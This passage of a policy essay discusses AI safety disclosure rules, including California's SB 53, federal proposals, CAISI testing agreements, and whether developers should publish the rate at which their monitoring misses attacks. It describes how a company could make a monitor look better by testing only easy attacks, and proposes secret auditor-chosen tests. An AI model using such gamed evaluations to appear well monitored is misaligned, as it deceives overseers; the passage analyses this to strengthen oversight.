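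The October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to tell federal officials more about how AI helps them build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It would need a confidentiality rule more than most proposals, because it covers the kind of information in entry (a). Officials could learn what they need from the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend, without collecting a description of every training method.

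The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on carrying out SB 53 in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It lists how officials triage incident reports among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It also expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. SB 53's secrecy rules make that harder, because Cal OES may not be able to pass the summaries on to Congress. Published findings or an audit of Cal OES would let other governments learn from California's experience without reading the filings.

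### Would companies write less?

Companies may respond to extra disclosure by writing vaguer reports. The evidence from other industries doesn't settle how much vaguer, but requiring specific details can limit the problem. If a report must include the number of attacks tested, the number missed and the date, a company can't just write "generally effective". It has to fill in the details, leave an obvious blank or lie, and a lie is easier to punish than a vague sentence.

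Requiring the company to report a number creates a different problem, because the company can make the test easier. Suppose it ran 100 attacks, and its monitoring missed 13 of the 50 hard ones and one of the 50 easy ones, which gives the 14% figure. If it tests only easy attacks next quarter, its miss rate falls to 2% although its monitoring hasn't improved. An auditor or agency should therefore choose some of the attacks and keep them secret until after the test, which makes the published result more reliable.

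Charnock and colleagues also note that a confidential outside review can make developers less averse to scrutiny. That supports giving the auditor everything and publishing only the conclusion. If the conclusion were secret too, readers would again have to trust the company and the agency.

### Which designs need compulsion?

Agency audits and private briefings suit voluntary testing because they mainly constrain officials and require little of developers. CAISI could add both to its agreements without asking companies to publish anything. It could also publish findings about partners' models if both sides agreed on the format and timing before testing began. A company might accept this in return for expert help, especially if it had time to fix faults before publication.

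Overrides and contested redactions are harder to use when access is voluntary, because a company that expects to lose the argument can stop sharing its models. Companies can also leave outside audits. In METR's joint exercise, for example, any developer could withdraw without public notice. The companies with the worst results have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

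Mandatory publication may even suit some developers. A company that publishes a 14% miss rate can look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival misses 40%. If both must publish, the company with better monitoring benefits. This incentive might explain why Anthropic reportedly pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks in talks over a Senate bill, though the account is second-hand: Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays it from Punchbowl. A legislator could require developers to publish the miss rate but disclose the training method only to the auditor.
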